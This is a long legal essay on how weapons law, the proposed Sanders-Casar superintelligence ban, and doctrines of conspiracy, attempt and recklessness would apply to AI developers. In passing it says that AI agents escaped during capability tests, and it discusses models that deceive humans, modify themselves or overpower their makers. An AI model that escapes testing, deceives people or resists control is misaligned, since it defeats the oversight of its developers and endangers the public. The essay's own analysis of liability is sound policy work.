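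The Biological Weapons Act 1974 does not specify a mental state for the offence of making or keeping a banned agent. Given *Sweet v Parsley* and the possible life sentence, an English court would almost certainly require proof that the defendant at least knew what he had. Under the more explicit Chemical Weapons Act, a toxic chemical is not a weapon if the person developing it intends only permitted uses, and the court must consider its type and quantity when deciding what he intended. The Act also makes it a crime to construct a building or install equipment intending it to be used to produce chemical weapons. An equivalent offence for AI would cover a company that built a data centre for a forbidden training run, even before the run began.

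American courts have also narrowed these offences where a literal reading gave absurd results. Carol Anne Bond, a microbiologist in Pennsylvania, learned that her husband had made her best friend pregnant, and spread irritant chemicals on the friend's car door, mailbox and front doorknob, hoping to give her a rash. The friend burned her thumb and rinsed it with water, and federal prosecutors charged Bond with using a chemical weapon. Her purpose was not peaceful, so the charge fitted the words of section 229. But in *Bond v. United States* (2014) the Supreme Court threw out the conviction, partly because nobody would ordinarily describe what she had done as chemical warfare. Its main reason was that Congress had not clearly meant to take over local crimes from the states. That reasoning would be little help to a company that sells its product in all fifty states.

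### Two scientists' cases that ended in other charges

In January 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague specialist at Texas Tech University, reported that thirty vials of plague bacteria were missing from his laboratory. Little more than a year had passed since the anthrax letters, and dozens of FBI agents came to Lubbock to investigate a possible theft by terrorists. Under questioning, Butler signed a statement that he had accidentally destroyed the vials, but he later withdrew the statement.

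Prosecutors never charged him with a biological weapons offence. They brought 69 other counts, including lying to the FBI, smuggling and mis-shipping plague samples, tax offences and defrauding his university over payments from drug companies. The jury acquitted him of lying to the FBI and of most of the plague charges, and nobody has ever established what happened to the vials. It convicted him on 47 counts, 44 of them about money and three about a package of plague samples he had sent to Tanzania without an export licence. He was sentenced to two years in prison, and an appeal court upheld the convictions in 2005.

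Steven Kurtz was an art professor at the University at Buffalo whose group, Critical Art Ensemble, made exhibitions about biotechnology. When his wife died of heart failure in May 2004, he called the emergency services. The responders noticed Petri dishes and laboratory equipment, and within a day or so federal agents in protective suits were searching the house. They found bacteria that schools and hobbyists commonly use. Subpoenas to his colleagues cited section 175, but the grand jury indicted him only for mail and wire fraud. Prosecutors alleged that Robert Ferrell, a geneticist at the University of Pittsburgh, had ordered $256 worth of bacteria for Kurtz in breach of the supplier's terms. Ferrell, who was seriously ill, pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour. A judge dismissed the case against Kurtz in April 2008, finding that the indictment, even if true, did not describe a crime.

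In both cases investigators began with a suspicious object and could not show a hostile purpose, very probably because there wasn't one. The purpose test worked insofar as neither man went to prison as a bioterrorist, but both were still prosecuted for years on other charges. Prosecutors who suspected an AI company of something terrible but could not prove its purpose would probably also turn to other charges, namely export violations, false statements and investor fraud. Those are easier to prove, but a conviction would be very weak evidence that the company had done anything dangerous.

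### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The bill that Sanders and Casar introduced would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying artificial superintelligence. It would also suspend work on the largest AI systems until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill went to a committee in each chamber, as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Its prospects are poor because Republicans hold the majority, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reported that Sanders intends to reintroduce it when the new Congress meets in January.

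The bill's sponsors, Sanders and Casar, changed their definition of superintelligence within three weeks. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their one-page summary of 3 September, defined it as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Arguably, such systems were already on sale by 2026. The definition released with the bill on 23 September, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Both versions also cover a system capable enough to disempower humanity, for instance by overthrowing the American government. Because the definition depends only on what the system can do, the bill lacks the test of the developer's purpose on which the biological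 and chemical weapons bans depend.

The bill also bans "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reported that Casar told reporters the bill targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more advanced versions of themselves without human input.

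The bill is most open to attack on this point. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argued that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits they want to ban. The criticism has force, because the sponsors warned in a statement on 23 September that existing models can hack into computers, create new viruses and automate research into smarter AI. Casar has said that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and the sponsors would presumably answer that if today's models have these abilities, companies should remove them. Their new department would supervise that work. But a ban on systems that millions of people already use needs a separate defence from a ban on something nobody has yet built.

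The sponsors propose what they call the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve, cancels its charter and permanently ends its business. The government could also seize intellectual property and other assets connected with a violation, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. Individuals could face up to twenty years in prison.

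### Reckless about what?

The sponsors' short summaries specify no mental state for any of these penalties, but press accounts of the bill as introduced do. The Standard reports that the prison terms apply to individuals who "recklessly" breach certain provisions, and that others could receive a ten-year ban from the AI industry. Tom's Guide also uses that word, and says those at risk of prison are certain company decision-makers and individuals unaffiliated with a company. So although the sponsors compare their bill to weapons law, their main criminal offence apparently requires neither a hostile purpose nor knowledge.

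Nobody has litigated the bill, but a court would probably read its recklessness standard as requiring the prosecution to prove that a manager consciously disregarded a substantial risk that the system was, or would become, superintelligent. The Supreme Court usually requires a guilty state of mind about the fact that separates innocent conduct from criminal conduct, as it did in *Staples* and later in *Ruan*. Under the bill, that fact would be the system's superintelligence, because training other AI models is ordinary business. If some other part of the bill carried a long prison sentence and stated no mental state, a court would probably require knowledge, as in *Staples*. The Court's presumption is about crimes, however, and a civil action to dissolve a company might require no proof of a mental state.

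Suppose a lab's own forecasters estimate a one-in-five chance that its next training run will produce a superintelligent system, and the managers go ahead. If the offence required knowledge, the managers would have a defence until they learned what they had made. Under a recklessness standard, they would be exposed to liability from the start. They could argue that the risk was justified, but the argument would be weak because Congress would already have decided that nobody should build such a system.

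The prosecutor would not have to show that anyone foresaw harm, either. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who endorsed the bill in a personal capacity, told the press that an existential catastrophe is the "most likely outcome" of the present path. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, expects superintelligence to go either extremely right or extremely wrong. Which of these views the managers shared would matter a great deal in a prosecution for causing deaths, but not in one under the bill. An executive who sincerely expected superintelligence to cure cancer would be as guilty as one who expected it to kill everybody.

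The required mental state would be easiest to prove against a company that has publicly announced superintelligence as its goal, because its managers could hardly claim they were unaware that they might build it. The sponsors also want to penalise attempts to violate or get round the ban, which would cover people who never come close to succeeding. The law of attempt and conspiracy has its own rules about what those people must intend.

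### Twenty years for a nuclear weapon?

*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes the bill's twenty-year maximum penalty as "similar to existing penalties related to unlawfully developing nuclear weapons". The sponsors repeated the comparison when they introduced the bill, but it is only partly right.

The most direct statutory ban on developing a nuclear weapon, 42 U.S.C. § 2122, makes it a crime for a private person to knowingly take part in developing one. Section 2272(b) sets a minimum sentence of twenty-five years and a maximum of life. The bill's maximum sentence for a superintelligence developer is shorter than that minimum.

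18 U.S.C. § 832(a) sets a maximum sentence of twenty years for wilfully taking part in, or knowingly giving material support to, a nuclear or other mass-destruction weapons programme run by a "foreign terrorist power". The number matches, and "related to" is loose enough to cover this offence, but the crime is helping terrorists or their state sponsors to get such weapons, which is very different from the work of a software company in San Francisco. Section 831 of the same chapter usually carries a maximum of twenty years for dealing unlawfully in nuclear material.

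Nuclear law does punish people with peaceful aims, though much less severely. Under section 2272(a), a person who wilfully builds a reactor without the required licence faces up to ten years in prison. The same subsection raises the maximum to life if the person intended to injure the United States or to give an advantage to a foreign nation. The Sanders and Casar bill has no such increase, at least according to the sponsors' summaries and press reports. On those accounts, its twenty-year maximum would apply both to a well-meaning executive and to someone who wanted the system in order to seize power.

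The nuclear offence is broader than the bill in one respect, because it applies to anyone who knowingly participates in development, including machinists. The bill's prison terms seem to be aimed largely at the people who make a company's decisions. A junior engineer would have more to fear from the ten-year industry ban.

### Peaceful purposes have no upper limit

If a legislature copied section 175(a) and substituted "AI system" for "biological agent", it would create an offence of knowingly developing an AI system for use as a weapon. This would cover a terrorist group that trained a model to design pathogens, but not frontier developers, who can truthfully say they have no such purpose.

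A copy of section 175(b) looks more promising, since a jury would decide whether a peaceful purpose reasonably justified a system of that type and scale. A company that sells customer-service software would struggle to explain why it needed a model that can design nerve agents. But the biological version works because peaceful uses of plague require limited quantities. A vaccine laboratory needs only so many vials, and a thousand times as many would look very odd. General intelligence has no comparable limit, because a company whose stated purpose is to cure all disease could always use a more capable model. The quantity test, which is central to weapons law, would therefore be of little use for AI.

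Weapons law has never dealt well with dangerous work done for peaceful purposes. In 2011 two teams of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. They wanted to know whether the virus could start a pandemic naturally. Some other scientists were appalled because an accident with the altered virus might start one. But the weapons statutes did not apply, because the work was bona fide research. The American government used funding rules instead, and in 2014 it paused its grants for experiments of this kind. Frontier AI developers are much more like Fouchier and Kawaoka than like a bioterrorist, so the purpose test would exempt them too.

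### Finding out afterwards

A second objection to the analogy is that a scientist who orders plague bacteria knows what they are, whereas an AI developer may not know what a model can do until after training and weeks of testing.

The contrast is real, but biological research can also have unexpected results. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had tried to make a contraceptive for mice by adding a gene to the mousepox virus. The altered virus killed mice that were naturally resistant to mousepox, and even some that had been vaccinated. The researchers had not set out to make a deadlier virus, and they committed no weapons offence by making one.

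The statutes punish possession and retention as well as development, so they also cover someone who ends up with a banned weapon by accident and knowingly keeps it. In 2014 workers clearing out a storage room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found six vials labelled as smallpox, apparently left there since the 1950s. By then federal law made it a crime to knowingly possess smallpox without government authority, with a minimum sentence of twenty-five years. The people who had unknowingly worked beside the vials for decades had committed no offence. Once the vials were discovered, the only safe course was to hand them over, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention later destroyed the virus.

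Applied to AI, this would make a lab liable only once its tests had revealed the forbidden capability and it kept the model anyway. Under the Chemical Weapons Act, a person accused of possessing a chemical weapon has a defence if he proves that he told the authorities as soon as he reasonably could after realising or suspecting what he had. A similar rule for AI would give labs a strong reason to report dangerous results quickly. It would also give them some reason not to test for the capability, although courts often treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge.

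However, an offence of possession has a serious weakness when applied to superintelligent systems, because it might take effect too late if it applies only once the developer knows what the system can do. A vial of smallpox stays in its freezer until someone moves it, but OpenAI's agents broke out during the tests that were supposed to establish what they could do. This weakness is probably the best argument for the recklessness standard in the Sanders and Casar bill, because a person can be reckless about a training run before it produces anything.

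### Objects banned whatever the motive

Supporters of a ban have a good reply to the argument about peaceful purposes, which is that weapons law does not always exempt them. The smallpox offence, 18 U.S.C. § 175c, has no exception for private research. A virologist who made the virus at home to develop a better vaccine would face the same twenty-five-year minimum sentence as a terrorist who made it.

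Nuclear explosives are an even closer precedent. From the late 1950s the American government spent years studying whether it could dig harbours and canals with nuclear explosions, and set off more than two dozen devices in the attempt. The purpose was peaceful, but an explosive that can move a hill can also destroy a city, so the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 bars states without nuclear weapons from making any "nuclear explosive devices", whatever their purpose. India, which never joined the treaty, described its first nuclear test in 1974 as a peaceful nuclear explosion, but few other governments were reassured. A British statute of 1998 makes it a crime to knowingly cause any nuclear explosion, with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

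The argument for treating superintelligence the same way is that the danger lies in what the system can do. If it could overpower its makers, their good intentions would protect nobody. Anyone who accepts that premise should consider a developer's motive about as relevant as the motive of someone who uses a hydrogen bomb to dig a canal. Many AI developers reject the premise. They think a superintelligent system could be made safe, and according to TechRadar, OpenAI has proposed raising limits on capability gradually as safety techniques improve. Virologists with a good laboratory could make a similar argument about smallpox, but Congress chose not to rely on their confidence that they could handle it safely.

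But a ban on an object requires a way of recognising it. Congress defined the smallpox virus to include any derivative with more than 85% of its gene sequence, which a laboratory can check. Physicists can calculate whether a device will produce a nuclear explosion before anyone assembles it. There is no comparable test for whether an AI "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains". Someone would have to decide which domains count, how many make "most", and whether to compare the AI with an average person or the best expert in each field. Models in 2026 outperform nearly all mathematicians on some problems but still make mistakes that a careful clerk would not.

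That vagueness would also make recklessness harder to prove. The less settled the definition, the more easily a manager can say, perhaps sincerely, that he never thought the next model would meet it. Congress could reduce the problem by naming particular tests and scores, or by letting the new department do so, but companies could then train their models to stay just below the threshold.

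## Conspiracy and attempt: punishing a plan before the system exists

Conspiracy and attempt apply much earlier than a ban on possessing a dangerous AI system. They are inchoate offences, which a person can commit before any harm occurs. Two people who agree to rob a bank are guilty of conspiracy even if the police arrest them on the way there. Prosecuting this early appeals to people who think nobody could stop a superintelligent system once it was running.

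American legislators have included attempt and conspiracy in AI bills. The Sanders and Casar bill covers attempts. Senator Hawley's earlier *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act* (2025) would prohibit importing AI technology from China or exporting it there, and its criminal penalties would also apply to anyone who wilfully attempts or conspires to do either. However, attempt and conspiracy usually require intent, even when the completed crime requires only recklessness.

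### What a prosecutor has to prove

Conspiracy requires at least two people to agree on a crime and intend that someone will commit it. The general federal offence is section 371, the U.S. Code's *Conspiracy to commit offense or to defraud United States* (2022), which also requires one of the conspirators to do something to advance the plan. This "overt act" can be as harmless as renting an office. The maximum sentence is five years, or less if the planned crime is a minor one. People who conspired to build a superintelligent system would therefore face at most a quarter of the maximum sentence in the Sanders and Casar bill, unless the bill set its own penalty for conspiring.

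English law doesn't require an overt act for conspiracy. Under section 1 of the *Criminal Law Act 1977*, people commit the offence by agreeing on a course of conduct that "will necessarily" involve a crime by at least one of them if they carry it out as they intend. They are guilty even if facts unknown to them make the crime impossible. Some researchers doubt that present methods can ever produce superintelligence. If building superintelligence were a crime, a group that agreed to build it with those methods would be guilty even if they could never work.

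One person acting alone can commit an attempt, but making a plan is not enough. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial step" that strongly corroborates the person's criminal purpose, and English law requires an act that is "more than merely preparatory". Buying ten thousand AI chips would probably not meet either test, since every AI company buys chips. Starting a training run whose design document names superintelligence as the target probably would, but by then most of the development work is done. Conspiracy therefore lets the authorities act much earlier. US federal law has no general offence of attempt, so a bill must expressly cover attempts to make them punishable.

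### Nobody agrees to an accident

On 13 January 1991, men in a passing van fired at a group of friends on a street in San Francisco's Hunter's Point neighbourhood, killing a fifteen-year-old boy. A jury acquitted one of the defendants, Jamal Swain, of murder but convicted him of conspiring to commit it.

In California, a person can commit murder without intending to kill, by doing something they know is dangerous to human life and consciously disregarding the danger, if someone dies as a result. Californian lawyers call this extreme form of recklessness "implied malice". In *People v. Swain* (1996), the trial judge had explained implied malice to the jury, so the jurors could have convicted Swain of conspiracy to murder without finding that anyone had planned to kill. The California Supreme Court reversed the conspiracy convictions of Swain and his co-defendant because conspiracy to murder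 requires an intent to kill. A reckless act becomes murder only when somebody dies, but a conspiracy is complete as soon as the parties have agreed and one of them has acted on the plan, when the victim may still be unharmed. The court noted that attempted murder already required an intent to kill.

Suppose the managers of a lab agree to run a test that they believe has a one-in-ten chance of killing people. A California prosecutor could at least consider a murder charge if people die. But if the police stop the test the day before, the managers have not conspired to murder, because their plan does not include a death. English law reaches the same result for a different reason, which is that a plan that might kill someone will not "necessarily" do so.

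This rule is sensible for ordinary risks. Most reckless plans end without injury, and it would be harsh to treat everyone who agrees to something dangerous as a would-be killer. Prosecutors can wait to see whether anyone is hurt. Waiting doesn't work if the risk is human extinction, because there would be no courts afterwards. That is a strong reason to want an offence for reckless AI development that applies before anyone is harmed, though it should not be conspiracy to murder.

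### A money changer who only suspected

Swain's case concerned a result, the death. A similar problem arises with circumstances, such as whether goods are stolen or money comes from crime. A person can commit some crimes without knowing a relevant fact. But under section 1(2) of the 1977 Act, a person is guilty of conspiring to commit such a crime only if they and at least one other party "intend or know" that the fact will exist.

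The leading case is *R v Saik* (2006). Saik ran a small bureau de change that made about £8,000 a year. Then he started buying large quantities of $100 bills and exchanged some $8 million in about nine months. Surveillance officers watched him meet another man in his car, rather than in his office, with sacks of sterling. Saik pleaded guilty to conspiracy to launder money, on the basis that he had *suspected* the money came from crime. The House of Lords quashed the conviction because suspicion, though enough for money laundering itself, was not enough for conspiracy.

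Later that year, in *Hasnain Suchedina v The Queen*, the Court of Appeal applied the rule to another money changer, who had taken in about £3.5 million in supermarket bags and holdalls and charged four times his usual rate. The court quashed his conviction and ordered a retrial, explaining that a conspirator must do more than accept the risk that the money is dirty. In 2010, in *The Queen v LK*, the High Court of Australia also required intention for conspiracy, even though recklessness would have been enough for the full offence.

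These cases would badly weaken a British version of the Sanders and Casar ban. Suppose a lab's forecasters put the chance that its next training run will produce a superintelligent system at one in five. If the run succeeded, the managers could be guilty of recklessly building such a system. Before then, they would not be guilty of conspiring to build one, because they neither intend nor know that the system will be superintelligent. A lab that had announced superintelligence as its goal would be at much greater risk of a conspiracy conviction, even if it thought success less likely.

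The Law Commission thought *Saik* was broadly correct in law, but that the law was too generous to defendants. In 2009 it recommended that recklessness about a circumstance be enough for conspiracy where the full offence requires recklessness or less. Defendants would still have to intend any result, such as a death. A court might well treat superintelligence as a circumstance, since the Commission uses that term for a quality that the conduct or its result must have. On that reading, the reform would cover the managers with the one-in-five forecast. Parliament has not adopted the recommendation.

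American federal law is less strict about what conspirators must know of the circumstances. In *United States v. Feola* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld a conspiracy conviction against a man whose gang had planned to rob drug buyers who turned out to be federal agents. He did not need to know they were agents, because the crime of assaulting a federal officer did not require that knowledge. But robbing drug buyers is plainly wrong whoever they are, and the Court left open what happens when the planned conduct appears innocent. Training an AI model appears innocent, so *Feola* is a weak basis for convicting people who didn't know their model would be illegal.

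### Making the activity itself the crime

Two drivers can conspire to race through a town centre if racing there is a crime, even though they can't conspire to kill a pedestrian by accident. Because they intend to race, a prosecutor doesn't have to show what they thought about pedestrians. A legislature can use the same method for AI by making the risky activity itself the offence.

How the law describes the activity matters greatly. The English case *R v Reed* (1982) gives two examples. In the first, two people agree to drive from London to Edinburgh in a time they can achieve without speeding only if traffic is unusually light. They have not conspired to speed, because they might not need to. In the second, they agree to rob a bank if it looks safe when they get there. This is a conspiracy to rob, because carrying out the plan means robbing the bank.

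If the law bans superintelligence, lab managers who agree to train the best model they can on next year's budget resemble the drivers, because their model may or may not turn out to be superintelligent. Managers who agree to build superintelligence "if our safety tests look good" resemble the bank robbers.

A limit on computing power avoids most of this trouble. In *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, Stan (2026) reports that the bill's temporary pause covers systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations (individual steps of arithmetic). Two managers who agree on a run of 10²⁶ operations, ten times the limit, intend exactly what the bill would forbid, and their order for computing time would be good evidence of the plan. But the limit also covers harmless projects. A conspiracy to break the pause would be much easier to prove than a conspiracy to build superintelligence,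 but it would also be a much less serious offense.

### Five researchers, a funder and a cloud provider

Suppose that building a superintelligent system is a crime and that seven parties contribute to a secret project to build one.

| Party | What they know and do | Have they joined the conspiracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Omar | They decide over dinner to build it, and Ruth rents an office the next day | Yes |
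| Priya | She learns the aim at her interview and writes the training code | Yes |
| Tomas | He knows the aim, thinks the project will fail, and works on it for the salary | Probably |
| Lena | She prepares data for what Ruth has told her is a medical model | No |
| The funder | He hears the aim in a pitch and invests $40 million for a third of the company | Yes |
| The cloud provider | It rents the group computing power at its usual price | Not on these facts |

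Ruth and Omar are guilty by the end of dinner in England, but under section 371 they aren't guilty until Ruth rents the office. Tomas's doubts don't help him, because a person can intend a result he thinks is unlikely. His best argument is that he doesn't care whether the project succeeds, but a jury may not believe him if he is working hard to make it succeed.

Lena has agreed only to help build a medical model. In England, later suspecting the truth would not by itself make her a conspirator. She is at greater legal risk if she is almost sure and avoids asking, because Lord Hope in *Saik* would have treated such wilful blindness as knowledge.

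Writing no code gives the funder little protection. The Court of Appeal's *Nigel Rush and Anor v R* (2026) concerned a fraud that cheated the British tax authorities of about £20 million. Alec Leighton and two associates lent money to the company behind the fraud through firms they ran, and received a share of the tax the company kept. Leighton said he had not known about the fraud when he helped with the loans, but the jury convicted him and the court refused him permission to appeal. An investor who knows the plan and expects to profit from it is in a similar position, but a pension fund that buys a few shares on the stock exchange is not, because it has agreed nothing with the people running the project.

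The cloud provider's position is harder to judge. The best guidance comes from two American cases, one about sales of sugar and the other about sales of morphine. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), wholesalers had sold sugar, yeast and cans that ended up at illegal stills near Utica, New York. The U.S. Supreme Court held that a supplier who knows a customer is making illegal spirits, but doesn't know of a conspiracy to make them, has not joined that conspiracy.

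Three years later the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Direct Sales v. United States* the other way. Direct Sales, a mail-order drug company, supplied morphine to John Tate, a doctor in a South Carolina town of about 2,000 people. An average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year. By late 1939 Tate was receiving 5,000 to 6,000 tablets of twice that strength every month. The federal narcotics bureau had warned the company that convicted doctors were using it as a source, but it kept selling in bulk at a discount. It once sent Tate a red sticker suggesting he anticipate his future needs. The Court upheld the company's conviction for conspiracy because it had actively encouraged Tate's crimes as well as knowing about them. The company also had a "stake in the venture", since it knew that its profits from the sales depended on his illegal trade.

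Computing power is currently more like sugar, because most customers use it lawfully and a large order proves little. If the provider merely notices that the project looks suspicious and keeps renting at the normal price, *Direct Sales* suggests it has probably not joined the conspiracy. The answer changes if its sales team knows the aim, offers a discount and advises Omar to split the work between several accounts so that the regulator won't notice. A licensing system for large training runs would make computing power more like morphine. The Court thought large sales of a restricted product could prove knowledge when the same sales of sugar would only raise suspicion. If the legislature creates a separate offence of helping, suppliers may be guilty of it even if they never join an agreement.

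### Junior staff, meetings and publications

An American conspirator can also be guilty of crimes he did not plan. In *Pinkerton v. United States* (1946), the Supreme Court held a man responsible for tax offences that his brother had committed in furtherance of their conspiracy, although there was no evidence that he took part in them directly. The usual test is whether the other person's crime was reasonably foreseeable. If Omar hacked a rival lab to steal its model, Priya might be guilty of the hacking because she should have foreseen it. Her guilt for conspiracy would depend on intent, but her guilt for hacking would require only something close to negligence. The Model Penal Code rejected this rule, and a legislature that applied conspiracy law to AI researchers would have good reason to exclude it.

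Junior staff are also at risk because a conspirator need not know how the plan works. In *Rush*, the Court of Appeal held that the jury didn't have to be sure that Nigel Rush, who helped run the metals side of the fraud, knew how the company falsified its tax returns. The court also quoted an earlier ruling that a person who knows what is going on can show his intention to take part by failing to stop it. On that principle, a new engineer who learns of an unlawful goal and is afraid to object could be found to have intended to take part.

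Meetings and friendships can become evidence too. Prosecutors in the *Rush* case used secret recordings of hotel meetings where people openly discussed fraud. The evidence in *Falcone* was weaker. Prosecutors relied partly on two visits that one sugar dealer had made to a restaurant popular with the distillers, where he was collecting money for the Red Cross and for a monument to Marconi. The Court did not think that such casual contact showed he knew of the conspiracy, but by then he had already been through a trial. AI researchers move between companies and often meet at conferences, so an investigator could find links between almost any two of them.

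The effect on publication is the hardest to measure. A scientist who publishes a better training method has not agreed with her readers to build anything, and American constitutional law protects people who argue in general terms for breaking the law. Public speech can still lead to a conspiracy charge. In 1968 a jury convicted the paediatrician Benjamin Spock and three other opponents of the Vietnam War of conspiring to help young men avoid the draft, based largely on public statements and meetings. An appeal court overturned all four convictions the next year, holding that when an agreement has both lawful and unlawful aims, prosecutors must prove that each defendant personally intended the unlawful ones. A court would probably apply that rule to a group that campaigned for superintelligence and also planned to build it. But some researchers would stop publishing rather than risk prosecution,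 even if a court would eventually protect them.

Requiring proof of each person's intent is the best answer to most of these worries. In *Direct Sales* the U.S. Supreme Court insisted on clear evidence of knowledge and warned against "piling inference upon inference". Under the English rules, a jury can convict Lena only if it is sure that she knew the aim and joined in. Judges can also match sentences to each person's role, as they did in the tax fraud, where Rush received six years and Leighton two years and nine months. This gives junior staff some reassurance, but it doesn't prevent wrongful convictions.

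Withdrawal offers a conspirator limited protection. Leighton's associate testified that Leighton had wanted nothing more to do with the trade after one of the hotel meetings, but the jury evidently didn't believe it. Even if it had, leaving a conspiracy doesn't undo the crime in England, because the agreement itself is the offence. In American federal law, withdrawal usually protects a person only from responsibility for what the others do later. The Model Penal Code offers a full defence, but only to someone who voluntarily gives up the criminal purpose and thwarts the conspiracy. That condition would suit a law meant to prevent dangerous AI systems, because it would give an engineer a strong reason to report a project while doing so might still stop it, rather than quietly resign and leave it running.

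## What makes taking a risk reckless

Conspiracy and attempt usually require intent, so they rarely cover a developer who foresees a catastrophe and hopes to avoid it. Recklessness fits that developer much better. A prosecutor must prove that the developer was aware of a risk, that the risk was substantial, and that the developer lacked an adequate reason to take it.

### Did the person see it?

For about twenty years, English law could treat people as reckless about dangers they had never noticed. James Caldwell set fire to a hotel and claimed he was so drunk that it hadn't occurred to him there might be people inside. The House of Lords held in his case in 1981 that someone is reckless if he creates an obvious risk and either recognises it and carries on or gives it no thought. "Obvious" meant obvious to a reasonable adult, even if the defendant was a child.

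The Lords abandoned that test in *R v G* (2003). Two boys, aged 11 and 12, lit newspapers in a yard behind a shop, threw them under a plastic dustbin and left. The fire spread to the shop and neighbouring buildings and did about £1 million of damage. Everyone at the trial accepted that neither boy had realised the fire might spread, but the judge had to tell the jury to make no allowance for their age, and it convicted them of arson. The Lords allowed their appeals. The Law Gazette's *Disclosure of information by prosecution*, a page of law reports, summarises their reasoning that a person who misses a risk may be stupid or unimaginative, but neither failing should expose him to conviction for a serious crime. Under the test they adopted, a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk that it will occur and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances known to him, to take that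 risk. This does not protect people who miss a risk because they chose to get drunk.

The *Model Penal Code* also requires awareness of the risk. A lab manager who never considered that a model might escape could have been reckless under the *Caldwell* test, but he is at most negligent under either modern test.

Juries don't have to believe a defendant who claims not to have noticed the risk. Kevin Peters drank for hours at an office party in Philadelphia, broke the barrier of a parking garage to get his car out, nearly sideswiped another driver and missed his exit twice. He was driving about 113 miles an hour and feeling for his phone on the floor when he hit a car and killed two people. He argued that nobody had told him he was too drunk to drive. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania replied in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Kevin R. Peters* (2026) that nobody needs a bystander's warning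 to know it is unsafe to point a loaded gun at someone's head. Earlier escapes by a company's own AI agents could serve as warning signs, as Peters's near miss and missed exits did.

The sincere optimist is a harder case. Suppose one manager believes his next model has a 10% chance of killing everybody, while a manager at another lab has read the same arguments and thinks they are nonsense. If both go ahead, the worried manager is much easier to convict, although he may have been more careful. This is an unattractive result because it gives managers a reason not to think about the danger, or at least not to admit that they have. But a complete optimist is probably rare. In England awareness of "a risk" is enough, so a manager who concedes even a one-in-ten-thousand chance has met the first condition, and the next question is whether taking that risk was reasonable.

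### How large a risk?

Almost everything people do creates some danger to others. Robinson (2003), in *Prohibited Risks and Culpable Disregard or Inattentiveness*, gives building a factory, driving to the theatre and opening an umbrella as examples. He describes a sliding scale in which the less likely a harm is, the worse it must be before the criminal law forbids the risk. A good enough purpose can also make a risk acceptable. Dynamiting rock to build a hospital may be acceptable even if setting off the same explosion to entertain an explosives club is not.

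Legal systems set different minimum probabilities of harm for recklessness. The *Recklessness Issues Paper* by the Victorian Law Reform Commission, which advises the Australian state of Victoria, compares several of these systems. The last column of the table shows how each test applies to a developer who foresees a 10% chance of killing people.

| Law | What the person must foresee | Is 10% enough? |
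|---|---|---|
| England and Wales | A risk | Yes |
| Model Penal Code | A substantial risk | Almost certainly |
| Australian federal law | A substantial risk | Almost certainly |
| New South Wales, for offences against the person other than murder | Possible harm | Yes |
| Victoria, for offences against the person | Probable harm | Probably not |

In Victoria, a person is reckless only if he knows that harm is probable, meaning likely to happen. Knowing that it might happen is not enough, however many people are at risk. A developer in Melbourne who saw a one-in-ten chance of human extinction could therefore argue that he was not reckless, however bad his reasons for taking the risk.

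"Substantial" is more flexible. The Victorian Law Reform Commission quotes an official guide to Australia's federal code, which suggests that the drafters chose the word for its "irreducible indeterminacy of meaning". The guide also cites a textbook's view that if conduct has no social value, anything more than a "bare logical possibility" of harm is substantial. Someone who puts one bullet in a thousand-chamber gun, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger for fun is plainly reckless, though the chance of a death is only 0.1%. But a surgeon may perform an operation that kills half the patients if they would all die without it. So a court needs some idea of why the defendant took a risk to decide whether it was substantial.

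### A game of "Russian poker"

In Pennsylvania, as in California, extreme enough recklessness can make a killing murder. In February 1945, James Malone, 17, was living in Lancaster with the family of his friend William Long, 13. Malone had taken a revolver from his uncle's house, and Long had found a cartridge for it. Malone suggested a game of "Russian poker", now better known as Russian roulette. Long said, "I don't care; go ahead." Malone held the gun against Long's side and pulled the trigger three times. The gun fired on the third pull, and Long died two days later.

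In *Commonwealth v. Malone* (1946), the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania upheld Malone's conviction for second-degree murder and his sentence of between five and ten years, even though the jury had accepted that he did not mean to kill. Malone testified that he had put the cartridge in a chamber where he did not expect it to fire. The court held that he had acted in "reckless and wanton disregard" of consequences that were "at least sixty per cent certain", a figure that appears to come from three pulls of the trigger on a gun with one bullet and five chambers. It called this state of mind malice, meaning callous disregard for the likely effects on others, and required neither a motive nor ill will to prove it.

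The Model Penal Code similarly treats a reckless killing as manslaughter ordinarily, but as murder if the circumstances show "extreme indifference to the value of human life". In English law, even an extremely reckless killing is manslaughter unless the killer intended death or serious injury.

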